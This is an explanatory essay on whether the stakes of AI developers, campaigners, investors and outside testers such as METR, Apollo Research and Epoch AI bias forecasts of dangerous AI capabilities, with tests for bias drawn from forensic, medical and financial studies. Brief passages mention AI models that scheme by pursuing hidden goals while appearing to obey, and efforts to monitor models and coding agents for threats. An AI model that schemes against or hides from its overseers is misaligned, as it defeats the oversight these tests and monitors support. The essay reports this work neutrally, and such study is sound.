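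Declaring the threshold met had milder consequences for Anthropic than its critics might assume. Besides the security projects and outside review, its plan for this threshold includes better testing of safeguards, logging all critical AI development, and using AI to search the logs for threats from employees or AI models. This would be expensive, but it does not require a pause. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, with protection against malicious insiders and the most capable states, but it does not commit to meeting that standard alone. Anthropic would have had much more reason to delay the declaration before February, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

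Anthropic's dealings with METR also suggest that it did not deliberately delay. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report appeared. Anthropic arranged METR's investigation itself, and according to McCandlish it began doing so earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. A company trying to hide the acceleration would have had little reason to invite experts to measure it. Anthropic could also have pointed to its assessment of Mythos 5.2 and waited for a model that clearly crossed the threshold.

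This is weaker evidence against unintentional delay. Employees who hoped the threshold was some way off could have invited METR in good faith and still been slow to accept what their own figures implied.

### Was it a message to investors?

Investors had reasons to welcome the determination. Anthropic told them in its prospectus that its success depended largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Mowshowitz thinks the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه* reports that sceptics saw the 2 November amendment as part disclosure and part marketing.

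If Anthropic wanted to excite investors, we would expect it to make the determination before the share sale, as it did, and to publicise it. Instead, the company mentioned the determination in a paragraph about risks, and Zinner found no announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence most likely to impress a buyer.

Neither fact rules out a promotional motive. American securities rules restrict how a company may promote itself during a share sale, and Anthropic could not have shown its evidence to investors without also showing it to competitors. But promotion is a poor explanation for the change between 2 and 10 November. By then METR had publicly reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. That claim was more impressive than a legal paragraph about the company's expectations, and it came from a more independent source.

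### Disclosure or a change of mind?

Investors can sue if a prospectus contains a false statement or omits something important. Lawyers worried about this would want Anthropic to disclose the threshold before selling any shares, and to stop describing things that had already happened as hypothetical. The amendments closely match what such lawyers would want. On 2 November Anthropic replaced a warning that it might miss an acceleration with an admission that it had missed one. After METR published, the statement that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold could have looked incomplete, and Anthropic replaced it five days later.

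The changes alone do not show that lawyers were behind them. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that companies revise a prospectus for several reasons, including questions from the regulator, new developments in the business and management's own choices about disclosure. The regulator normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after completing its review, so its letters to Anthropic may eventually show whether it asked for this change. A fear of lawsuits also explains the disclosure better than the determination, because Anthropic could have described METR's findings, kept the words "may imminently meet" and decided later.

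If Anthropic was honestly updating its view, its statements should have followed the evidence, and they did move in the same direction. Mowshowitz lists published estimates of the acceleration that rose from at least 1.5 in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card and about 1.9 in METR's report. Anthropic also had new evidence, because at least two of the unreleased models finished training after the 15 July cut-off for METR's judgement of the August report. People without Anthropic's stake had also underestimated the acceleration. METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

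This explanation does not easily account for Anthropic's change from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days. METR's findings came largely from Anthropic's own data, so their publication should not have told the company much about its progress. Anthropic may have finished an internal analysis that week, or the publication may have made it more cautious about its wording. A company that honestly changed its mind and one that was afraid of being sued would both have filed the amendment before the shares went on sale. Both could also be true of Anthropic, since securities law exists partly to make companies disclose what they believe.

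The training delay does not distinguish between them either. Six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and a company that really expected dangerous acceleration might well accept it. But Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the listing, when it could no longer reduce the price the company had received for its shares. Mathur and KTVU give the date of the announcement but not the date of the decision, which would be more informative.

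On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the speed of Anthropic's progress and where the company stood against its policy. If the report includes Anthropic's August and November forecasts for its next models, readers will be able to see whether the forecast changed or only the company's willingness to declare the threshold met.

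## What do campaigners, opponents of regulation and outside testers have at stake?

Anthropic was about to sell shares when it declared its threshold met, so critics asked who would profit. Campaigners for AI laws, lobbyists against them and outside testers also have a stake in how close the danger looks.

### Campaigners and safety researchers

A campaign group that wants a law usually benefits from forecasts that dangerous capabilities will arrive soon, because legislators and donors tend to put off problems that look distant. But the earliest date isn't always the most useful. Suppose a bill would need three years to pass and take effect. If models will cross a dangerous threshold in four years, the bill is urgent. If they will take fifteen, legislators can wait, and if they will take only one, the bill will come too late. A campaigner who shaded her forecast to help this bill would say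 four years, even if she believed the threshold was one year away.

ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to the group, who discloses the connection, argues that testing AI models does more harm than good and suggests that people who fund it should support ControlAI or similar campaigns instead. The essay's case for a ban doesn't depend on dangerous AI arriving soon. The adviser argues that reasonable disagreement among experts about whether a research programme could lead to human extinction is reason enough to stop it. A campaigner who argues this way can accept a later forecast and still support a ban, although a near date would attract more attention.

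One reader who replied to the essay defended selective communication. The reader argued that people who are now complacent about AI will later wish someone had pushed them harder, so sharing the information that alarms them is more cooperative than giving an unbiased account, but conceded that this was not a solid basis for decisions. A campaigner who followed this advice could make only true statements and still leave an audience expecting danger too soon. A single comment is not evidence that campaign groups do this.

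Campaigners can lose credibility when they predict an early date and it passes uneventfully. A mistaken forecast of 2027 will be obvious in 2028, while someone who says 2050 won't face that embarrassment for decades. How much this restrains campaigners depends on whether their audience remembers. One essayist expects that if November 2031 arrives without a catastrophe, the people who now give two or three years will say five or ten, and later fifteen. If supporters forgive each postponement, campaigners have little to lose by naming a near date.

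Some people who warn about AI have also acted against their financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI shares so that he could criticise the company, which is good evidence that he was not speaking for money but much weaker evidence that his forecast dates are right. Safety researchers employed by developers can have a financial incentive to play down risks. When one took a job at Anthropic that involved assessing its model Claude, a critic asked why the researcher was comfortable accepting shares, since they could lose value if the researcher found that further training was unsafe.

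### Do safety researchers gain by inflating the danger?

Participants in one online exchange disagreed about whether safety researchers have an incentive to exaggerate AI risk. They were discussing a survey in which specialists gave different estimates of the risk from superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. One participant doubted that the researchers had much incentive to inflate the danger, since anyone who wanted wealth and fame could find many better careers. Another replied that their job security and status depended entirely on the risk being high. A third pointed out that people at AI safety organisations have skills that many employers want, which makes job security a weak explanation. Status is harder to dismiss, because a researcher who has warned about AI for ten years could find other work fairly easily but would still have to admit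 to a decade of misplaced alarm if the risk proved low.

The best objection in the exchange was that this kind of explanation is too easy to vary. Anyone can reverse it and say that developers play down the risk to protect their profits and reputation, or replace AI with nuclear war or climate change and make the same accusation against specialists in those fields. An explanation that would fit almost any forecast doesn't help decide which forecast is biased. The objector accepted that motivated reasoning might account for part of the gap, but wanted more evidence before believing it.

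Selection effects in both groups could also produce the gap. People who put the chance of catastrophe below 1% may never become safety researchers. General forecasters who put it higher may leave to work on AI safety, which would lower the average among those who remain.

The same forecast can easily draw opposite accusations of bias. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, describes AI systems rapidly taking over AI research. Someone suspicious of campaigners could attribute its early dates to a wish to alarm the public. One critic instead found that its assumptions closely matched what OpenAI would want investors to believe. The critic did not accuse Kokotajlo of lying or taking money, but thought his years at OpenAI had shaped which facts and arguments he saw. A defender answered that Kokotajlo had held similar views before he joined the company and that most of the main authors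 had never worked there. The critic replied that OpenAI had influenced the particular path the scenario follows, rather than the general idea that AI might improve itself.

The defender's answer counts against the claim that OpenAI created Kokotajlo's beliefs. The critic's narrower claim is harder to test because doing so would require a detailed record of what Kokotajlo expected before he joined.

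### Opponents of regulation

Investors, chip makers and companies that release open models, which anyone can download, often have reason to prefer forecasts that put dangerous capabilities far in the future. If the danger is near, governments have a stronger case for requiring tests, limiting releases and controlling chip exports.

Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with holdings in many AI companies, opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen argued that it was a basic mistake to think AI would decide to kill humanity. He also wrote that AI safety experts are paid to be pessimistic and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. Readers should apply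 the same caution to his statements, because his firm invests in AI companies. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter AI rules.

Meta opposed the same bill, arguing that it would discourage companies from releasing open models. Meta was then giving away its Llama models. Open models make many safeguards difficult because the developer can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, or take it back. A company whose strategy depends on open releases therefore loses more than most when someone declares that a dangerous threshold is close. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears of human extinction and argued that existing AI understood the world less well than a house cat. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company that pursues an alternative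 to language models, possibly because he believes language models have fundamental limits. He still gains if other people believe this too.

Export controls and pauses in training would cost the chip maker Nvidia sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei said about AI, and objected to what he saw as a claim that only Anthropic could build it safely. But in March 2024 Huang had predicted that within five years AI would do well on any test that people take, a forecast likely to encourage customers to buy chips.

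A company like Nvidia gains most if the public expects useful AI abilities soon and dangerous ones much later. The two are hard to separate, because a model that can help a chemist design a drug may also help someone design a poison. Comparing what a company tells its customers with what it tells lawmakers is therefore a fair check on its forecasts.

Opponents of regulation also have reasons to predict accurately when AI will reach dangerous capabilities. An investor who misjudges how fast AI is improving will lose money, and a disaster involving an open model would probably bring stricter rules than the ones its developer had resisted. People can also oppose a law without forecasting when AI will become dangerous. Meta's complaint about Senate Bill 1047 concerned the burden on developers, and someone who expected dangerous models within a year could have agreed with it.

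### Testers who need developers' cooperation

The case for outside testing is that developers have too much at stake to be the only judges of their own models. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Outside testers have conflicting incentives. They attract more money and attention when danger seems close, but they also need developers to let them examine unreleased models, and a developer can refuse a tester that embarrasses it. A tester could respond to both incentives by sounding alarmed about AI in general while writing mildly about the model it has just examined.

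METR relies mainly on donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its rules used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of how METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Barnes had worked at OpenAI, and she sold all her shares in the company to reduce any real or perceived conflict.

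METR still depends on developers for access to their models and for large amounts of free computing to run them. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR began with informal arrangements, and no company had formally committed to giving it access. METR lists 22 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three, done without company involvement, covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which METR could study without permission because anyone can download them.

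METR also has a reason to make its work sound urgent. Its *Why donate?* tells donors that its research on the length of tasks AI can complete is "now central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts". But the same appeal advertises an experiment in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, which should make readers more cautious about claims of rapid progress. METR evidently expects donors to value findings whether they support or weaken such claims.

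Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden goals while appearing to obey. In December 2024, it was still seeking seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). It now works more like a commercial auditor. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally charges its clients a fair market price. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it tests, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules make it hard for a developer to buy a particular result, but a developer that dislikes a result can still hire someone else next time.

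Apollo has another stake because it also sells safety products, and it would lose business if customers came to think AI agents were harmless. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had raised money from investors and was building tools to monitor AI agents that write code. Apollo expects demand for its research and tests to continue "with increasing AI capabilities and risks", and predicts that frontier AI safety will become a large market.

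Apollo reserves a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders, to guard its mission. Kokotajlo is the first to hold it. He may well resist investors who want Apollo to go easy on a client, but because he is known for forecasting early dates, it is less obvious that he would curb exaggeration.

Apollo Research decided to open an office in Washington because of much greater interest from the US government, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). That interest gives Apollo more influence as well as more business. In November 2026, Apollo also announced a four-month pilot with OpenAI, in which six evaluators would look at training, testing and the use of models inside the company. Apollo therefore has a lot to gain if people take its warnings about danger seriously, but it could also lose a lot by quarrelling with OpenAI.

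The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has no products to sell. It argues that third-party tests often have legitimacy because the testers are independent and have no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. But a government institute still has stakes, because ministers are more likely to fund it if they think the danger is serious, but they also want AI companies to invest in the country. The ControlAI adviser's essay points out that the institute has worked with Google DeepMind as part of a wider collaboration on "accelerating safe and beneficial AI progress".

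The essay calls all three testers subordinate to AI companies. The adviser reports that unnamed insiders said they could not criticise developers publicly without losing access. The adviser also lists senior staff at METR and the UK institute who used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One reply compares these moves to those between Wall Street and its regulators, who recruit from the industry because few other people have the expertise. It treats the fear of losing access as a much better criticism.

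METR's dealings with Anthropic are evidence against the strongest version of that criticism. METR publicly found Anthropic's safety argument inadequate in May 2026, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access that summer. But Anthropic is only one developer, and it says it wants outside scrutiny. A tester with less standing than METR might not risk publishing such a finding, and outsiders would not know what it had withheld.

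### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Readers can allow for a tester's dependence on a developer only if they know about it. In November 2024, the research nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of new, very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of them, while other leading models had solved less than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

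A contractor for Epoch complained online that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this earlier. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's leadership accepted that it should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the agreement.

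Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned, and it had the solutions to most of them. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch admitted that it had not done so systematically. Epoch could still test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.

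The arrangement left outsiders unable to check o3's score properly. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, but had not finished them when OpenAI announced the result. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated or that the score was wrong. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than danger, but forecasters use results like these to judge how fast AI is improving. If a developer's access to the answers inflated a score, forecasts based on it would predict dates that are too early.

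Epoch promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and access to data from the start, and it now publishes a list of its larger funders and clients. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists two more FrontierMath projects that it took on for OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of the benchmark's data, as well as work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares because it expects them to gain value in the situations where its research matters most. It therefore has some financial interest in the industry's growth, but readers can now take that into account.

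The funding pages of METR and Epoch AI also show links between testers. The UK institute has given money to METR, METR worked with Epoch on a programming benchmark, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both METR and Epoch. When these organisations agree about how close a threshold is, that is weaker evidence than agreement between groups that share no funders.

### Stakes and restraints compared

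| Party | Stake | Expected direction | Restraining force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign groups, such as ControlAI | New laws, donations, attention | Near dates, but far enough away for a law to help | Lost credibility when a date passes |
| Safety researchers | Status and careers; for some, shares in a developer | Near dates; shares pull towards distant ones | Other job prospects; embarrassment over failed forecasts |
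| Investors, such as Andreessen Horowitz | Value of AI companies | Distant dates for danger, near dates for profitable abilities | Losses from misjudging the technology |
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia | Chip sales, freedom to export | Distant dates for danger, near dates for useful abilities | Outsiders can compare claims made to customers and lawmakers |
| Open-model developers, such as Meta in 2024 | Freedom to release models | Distant dates | Backlash if an open model causes serious harm |
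| METR | Donations, influence, free access to models | Near dates in general; mild findings about particular models | No money from AI companies; a record of published criticism |
| Apollo Research | Fees, product sales, investment, access | Near dates in general; mild findings about clients | No fees tied to results; staff recusal; an independent director |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public budget, access, the government's hopes for AI investment | Budget favours near dates; access and investment favour mild findings | No products to sell |
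| Epoch AI | Donations, contracts with developers, AI shares | Faster progress; results that suit clients | Published funding list; editorial independence; problems with hidden solutions |

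## How can a biased forecast be told from an honest mistake?

The stakes in the table suggest which way each party's interests would bias its forecasts, if they did. To tell whether a forecast is biased, a reader must know what an honest forecast would look like. A forecaster with no stake may still publish a date much earlier than the one she thinks likely, because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early.

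### An early planning date can be honest

Suppose Mara's company wants safeguards in place when its models cross the next biology threshold. Every month that the safeguards are ready before the crossing costs the company c_early, and every month that a model is over the threshold without them costs c_late. Moving the planning date *a* back by a month saves c_early if the crossing is still to come, and costs c_late if it has already happened. The best date is the one at which the expected saving equals the expected cost:

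P(crossing by *a*) = c_early / (c_early + c_late)

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, the right-hand side is 1/10, so the company should be ready by the date that Mara thinks has a 10% chance of being too late.

Mara's median forecast for this threshold is 24 months, so she thinks the crossing is as likely to come before then as after. She uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the delay can be long but never negative. With a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale, she puts the chance that the crossing comes between 11 and 53 months from now at about two-thirds. Her 10th percentile is 24 × e^(−1.28 × 0.8), or about 9 months. She can therefore tell the company to be ready in 9 months without being biased, even though her median is 24.

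Engineers use the same reasoning for electricity grids with a lot of renewable power. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that grid operators can set their reserves at a percentile that depends on the ratio of the two costs. The exact rule depends on how the costs grow. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) covers both costs that grow in proportion to the error and costs that grow with its square. With squared costs and the same nine-to-one ratio, Mara's best planning date would be about 17 months, because squaring heavily penalises the small chance of being ready many years too soon.

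An outsider who sees only "9 months" could mistake Mara for an alarmist. If her beliefs are sound, the crossing will come after her planning date nine times out of ten, so the date will look too early to anyone who grades it as a forecast. Even without a planning date, one set of beliefs can produce several honest answers. Mara's most likely date is about 13 months away, her median is 24 and her mean is 33. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unkown directive* (2015) examines how to interpret a single number when nobody knows which summary the forecaster chose.

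A campaigner could also use planning as an excuse for a date she prefers on other grounds. One way to check is to work out how much worse being late would have to be than being early to justify the date. If she shares Mara's beliefs but says that safeguards must be ready in 3 months, being late would have to be more than 200 times as bad as being early. She can then defend that ratio or withdraw the date. This check works only if she publishes her median or, better, her full range of probabilities.

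Economists have a more formal check for when they don't know how a forecaster, such as a government agency, weighs errors in one direction against errors in the other. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (2023) describes a method from 2005 that estimates this weighting from the forecaster's past errors, then tests whether the errors fit it. Suppose a forecaster's dates come before the event 90% of the time. If she is consistently planning for the 10th percentile, the figure should be about 90% whether the latest test scores were alarming or reassuring. If it is 99% after alarming scores and 60% after reassuring ones, a fixed weighting can't explain her record.

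The result can depend on which information the economist checks the errors against. The method also can't show whether the forecaster is trying to avoid a loss to themselves or to society. A forecaster who always names early dates because they bring in donations makes the same forecasts as one who does so for fear that society will prepare too late.

### Four tests and what can defeat them

The most obvious test compares the average signed errors of different groups. A signed error is the forecast date minus the actual date, so it is positive when the forecast was too late. If forecasts by developers' employees are six months too late on average, and academics' forecasts of the same threshold crossings are right on average, the developers' interests may explain the gap. A sudden breakthrough would make both groups' forecasts late by a similar amount, so it would have little effect on the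 gap. But selection effects could also produce a gap, as could differences in what the groups know or in the baseline they use to measure uplift.

Grading forecasts too soon can also make an accurate forecaster look biased. Suppose she gives a median of 24 months for each of ten separate thresholds, and models cross five of them within that time. If someone grades her at month 24 using only those five, every crossing will have come sooner than her median. She will seem biased towards late dates, although the other five crossings will all come later than her median.

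Comparing the same person's forecasts before and after a change of employer removes differences in temperament and training. If Mara's forecasts were accurate at a university and six months too late after she joined a developer, it is reasonable to suspect that her new stake biased them. But she also saw unreleased models in the new job, and she may have taken it because she already thought the danger was further off. The comparison can also clear someone of suspicion. Mara's colleague who left for the campaign group forecast six months both before and after she moved, so her new employer had not changed her mind.

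Testing how people respond to news measures motivated reasoning more directly. Mara went wrong by looking for leaked questions but not for missed abilities. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI will reach a dangerous capability within a year, then gets evidence that is twice as likely if it will as if it won't. Her forecast should rise to 67%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction should lower it to 33%. If she rises only to 55% after the alarming evidence but falls to 33% after the reassuring evidence, she is giving too little weight to the news she dislikes.

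The comparison has to use odds, because equal evidence doesn't always produce equal changes in percentage points. From a starting probability of 10%, the same two pieces of evidence should move Mara's forecast up to 18% or down to 5%. The test's weakness is that someone must decide which pieces of evidence are equally strong. If leaked questions are much more common than missed abilities, for example, she was sensible to look for leaks first. Researchers would need to decide how strong each piece of evidence is before seeing anyone's forecast, preferably with help from people who have no stake in the result.

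The best defence against selection effects is to assign experts' stakes at random. Researchers give all the experts the same evidence and randomly assign whom each one works for. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between their answers must come from the assignment. Researchers can detect this effect without knowing the right answer, but they need the right answer to tell which of two opposing groups is wrong.

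Realistic stakes are hard to create in an experiment. Researchers can't randomly assign people to spend ten years building an AI company, so most experiments use small stakes that last a few hours or days. Participants who guess the experiment's purpose may also try harder to be fair. Larger trials are possible when someone controls the payments, as in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors.

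### How many forecasts would a test need?

Suppose a stake shifts forecasts by 6 months, while individual errors have a standard deviation of 18 months. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the shift and, with a two-sided test, a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of forecasts needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (18 / 6)² ≈ 141

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A shift of 12 months would need about 35 forecasts in each group, but a shift of 3 months would need about 565. Following the same people through a change of employer could require fewer people. If the correlation between a person's errors in the two jobs were 0.8, about 28 people would be enough, provided they had all made gradable forecasts in both jobs.

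The formula assumes independent forecasts, but forecasts of the same few crossings are not independent. Suppose 47 employees of AI developers each forecast the same three crossings, for 141 forecasts in total. They read the same internal test results, so their errors about any one crossing have a correlation of 0.5, even after the researcher removes surprises that also affected the comparison group. Their 141 forecasts then give about as much information as 6 independent ones. Adding more forecasters would hardly help, because with three crossings and this correlation, the total can never exceed the equivalent of 6 independent forecasts. If the comparison group's errors are correlated in the same way, the researcher could reliably detect only a shift of about 29 months or more.

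Bias would be easier to detect if more models had crossed capability thresholds, but developers have made few threshold determinations. A precautionary determination, such as the one for Claude Opus 4, doesn't provide a crossing date. A modest bias could therefore be common among AI forecasters without showing up in their records, so failing to find one is weak evidence that they are impartial.

### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

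Courts have a similar problem with expert witnesses, and psychologists have tested it experimentally. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous a set of offenders were. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to a side, deceiving some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All the experts scored the same four case files, according to a summary from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS, 2014).

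Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, and other comparisons in the experiment found smaller effects. In the sample-size calculation, a six-month shift is 0.33 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.85 would be a shift of about 15 months. A researcher could detect an effect that large with about 22 people in each group, far fewer than a study of a modest bias would need.

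Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts received $400 and a 15-minute briefing from a lawyer, a small stake compared with a career at an AI company. Murrie told the magazine that people talk about hired guns but "nobody thinks they're the hired gun". His remark fits motivated reasoning better than deliberate misreporting, although the two can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

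The experts used two rating tools, and the side they worked for affected their ratings more on the tool that left more to their judgement. Palo Alto University attributes this to how heavily the PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathic traits, depends on the expert's inferences about a person. The other tool, the Static-99R, is more structured. If AI forecasters behave similarly, a stake should influence their forecasts more when the threshold depends on words such as "meaningful" or "many" than when it is a fixed test score.

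The random-assignment experiment shows that working for a side can change an expert's opinion, but in real trials experts also choose their sides. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. She measured their support for it on a scale from 1 to 9 and asked whose cases they would accept. The 140 who would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court averaged 3.33, while the 18 who would work for the defence but not the prosecution averaged 2.04. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The answers are hypothetical, and only 351 of the 962 people who received the survey completed it. Still, the survey and the experiment together suggest that selection and allegiance can both skew the opinions a court hears.

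Later experiments have produced less consistent results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, randomly assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to work for the defence, an alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Everyone judged the credibility of the same deliberately ambiguous allegation. Among those who used the standard method, the average rating out of 100 was 28 for the alleged victim's side, 24 for the court and 22 for the defence. These averages were in the expected order, but the differences across the whole sample were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.060).

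Otzipka and Volbert did find a significant difference in the evidence that participants named as most important (*p* = 0.047). Those working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's side. A result so close to the usual 5% limit needs replication, and two earlier teams got conflicting results from the same materials. Still, the finding suggests that a stake may affect which evidence people emphasise even when its effect on their final number is too small to detect. Half of the participants used a structured method for weighing competing explanations, which had no significant effect on the bias.

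### Companies that pay for trials of their own products

In medicine, sponsors often design the studies they pay for. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies (*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, 2017). It found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), but Cochrane rated this evidence as low quality. Only four papers covered harms, and their results were too imprecise to show much.

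The standard checks on method didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others at assigning patients fairly and reporting the outcomes they had promised, and did better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings through some bias that the standard checks miss.

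The comparison alone can't establish that causal claim. Nobody randomly assigned sponsors to the studies, and a company may mainly pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. Companies can also compare their drug with a weak rival treatment or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and either would produce the same gap even if the trials were run properly.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Trials that made their full protocol public were not clearly less likely to favour the sponsor, with 90% doing so compared with 84% of the rest. But these were the most cited trials, and doctors may cite a trial because its treatment worked,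 so the percentages probably overstate how often sponsored trials succeed.

### Stock analysts and their banks' clients

Finance offers a better way to check predictions, because they can be compared with share prices without relying on anyone's judgement. The bank that manages a company's first sale of shares, its underwriter, earns fees from the company and often employs analysts who advise investors whether to buy. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), studied 391 American companies that first sold shares in 1990 and 1991. They counted the "buy" recommendations made within a year of each company's sale and found 112 from the underwriters' analysts and 102 from analysts elsewhere.

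Underwriters' analysts made worse recommendations than other analysts, even though an underwriter has inspected the company closely. A year after a recommendation, the shares that underwriters' analysts had recommended were on average 5.3% behind those of similar-sized companies, while the shares other analysts had recommended were 13.1% ahead. The gap was still 15.5 percentage points after Michaely and Womack allowed for the company's size and industry and the timing of the recommendation.

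They then made the comparison within each bank. At 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the analysts' recommendations did better when the bank had not managed the sale, so the gap is unlikely to have come from a few banks with poor analysts. Selection could still explain it, because a company may hire whichever bank honestly thinks most highly of it. That bank's analysts would then be too optimistic about its clients in particular, even if nobody pressured them.

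In the 30 trading days before the recommendations, shares that the underwriters' analysts recommended had fallen by 1.6% on average, while those that other analysts recommended had risen by 4.1%. Banks may have been trying to support clients whose shares had fallen. But an analyst who sincerely thought a share was worth $18 would also recommend it if the price fell to $14.

Michaely and Womack could not fully separate a strategic conflict of interest from honest overvaluation, so they asked 26 investment professionals which explanation was more convincing. Twenty-three chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, who had reason to prefer the innocent explanation. But these answers are opinions about motive and don't settle what the analysts believed.

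### What carries over to AI forecasting

The studies of experts, drug companies and analysts make it hard to argue that expertise or good intentions keep AI forecasters from being biased by their stakes. One place to look for bias is the baseline for measuring uplift, which developers choose much as drug companies choose the rival treatment. A careful test with a convenient baseline could pass every check on its method and still mislead. A developer's employees have better information because they have seen the unreleased models, but they won't necessarily forecast better, since underwriters' analysts also had better information and did not forecast better.

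The size of these effects doesn't carry over to AI forecasts, because a gap in risk scores or share returns can't be converted into months, and an AI developer's stake may be much larger than a $400 fee. The direction of the bias is also less predictable. A prosecutor wants a high risk score and a drug company wants its drug to work, but a developer may gain both from forecasting that a dangerous capability will arrive early and from being late to determine that it has arrived. If some developers' forecasts lean early and others lean late, their average error could be close to zero even though most of them are biased.

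Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities are also harder to grade than the 214 stock recommendations, which could be checked against share prices, usually within a year. Developers usually decide for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold, so a stake can affect both the forecast and the result used to grade it.

Michaely and Womack's comparison of each bank with itself would be worth copying. Developers' employees could forecast when their own company's models and competitors' models will cross the same threshold. If their forecasts were consistently later, relative to the actual dates, for their own models than for competitors', their stake might be the reason. But they would also know much more about their own models, so researchers would also need to check whether competitors' employees made the opposite error.

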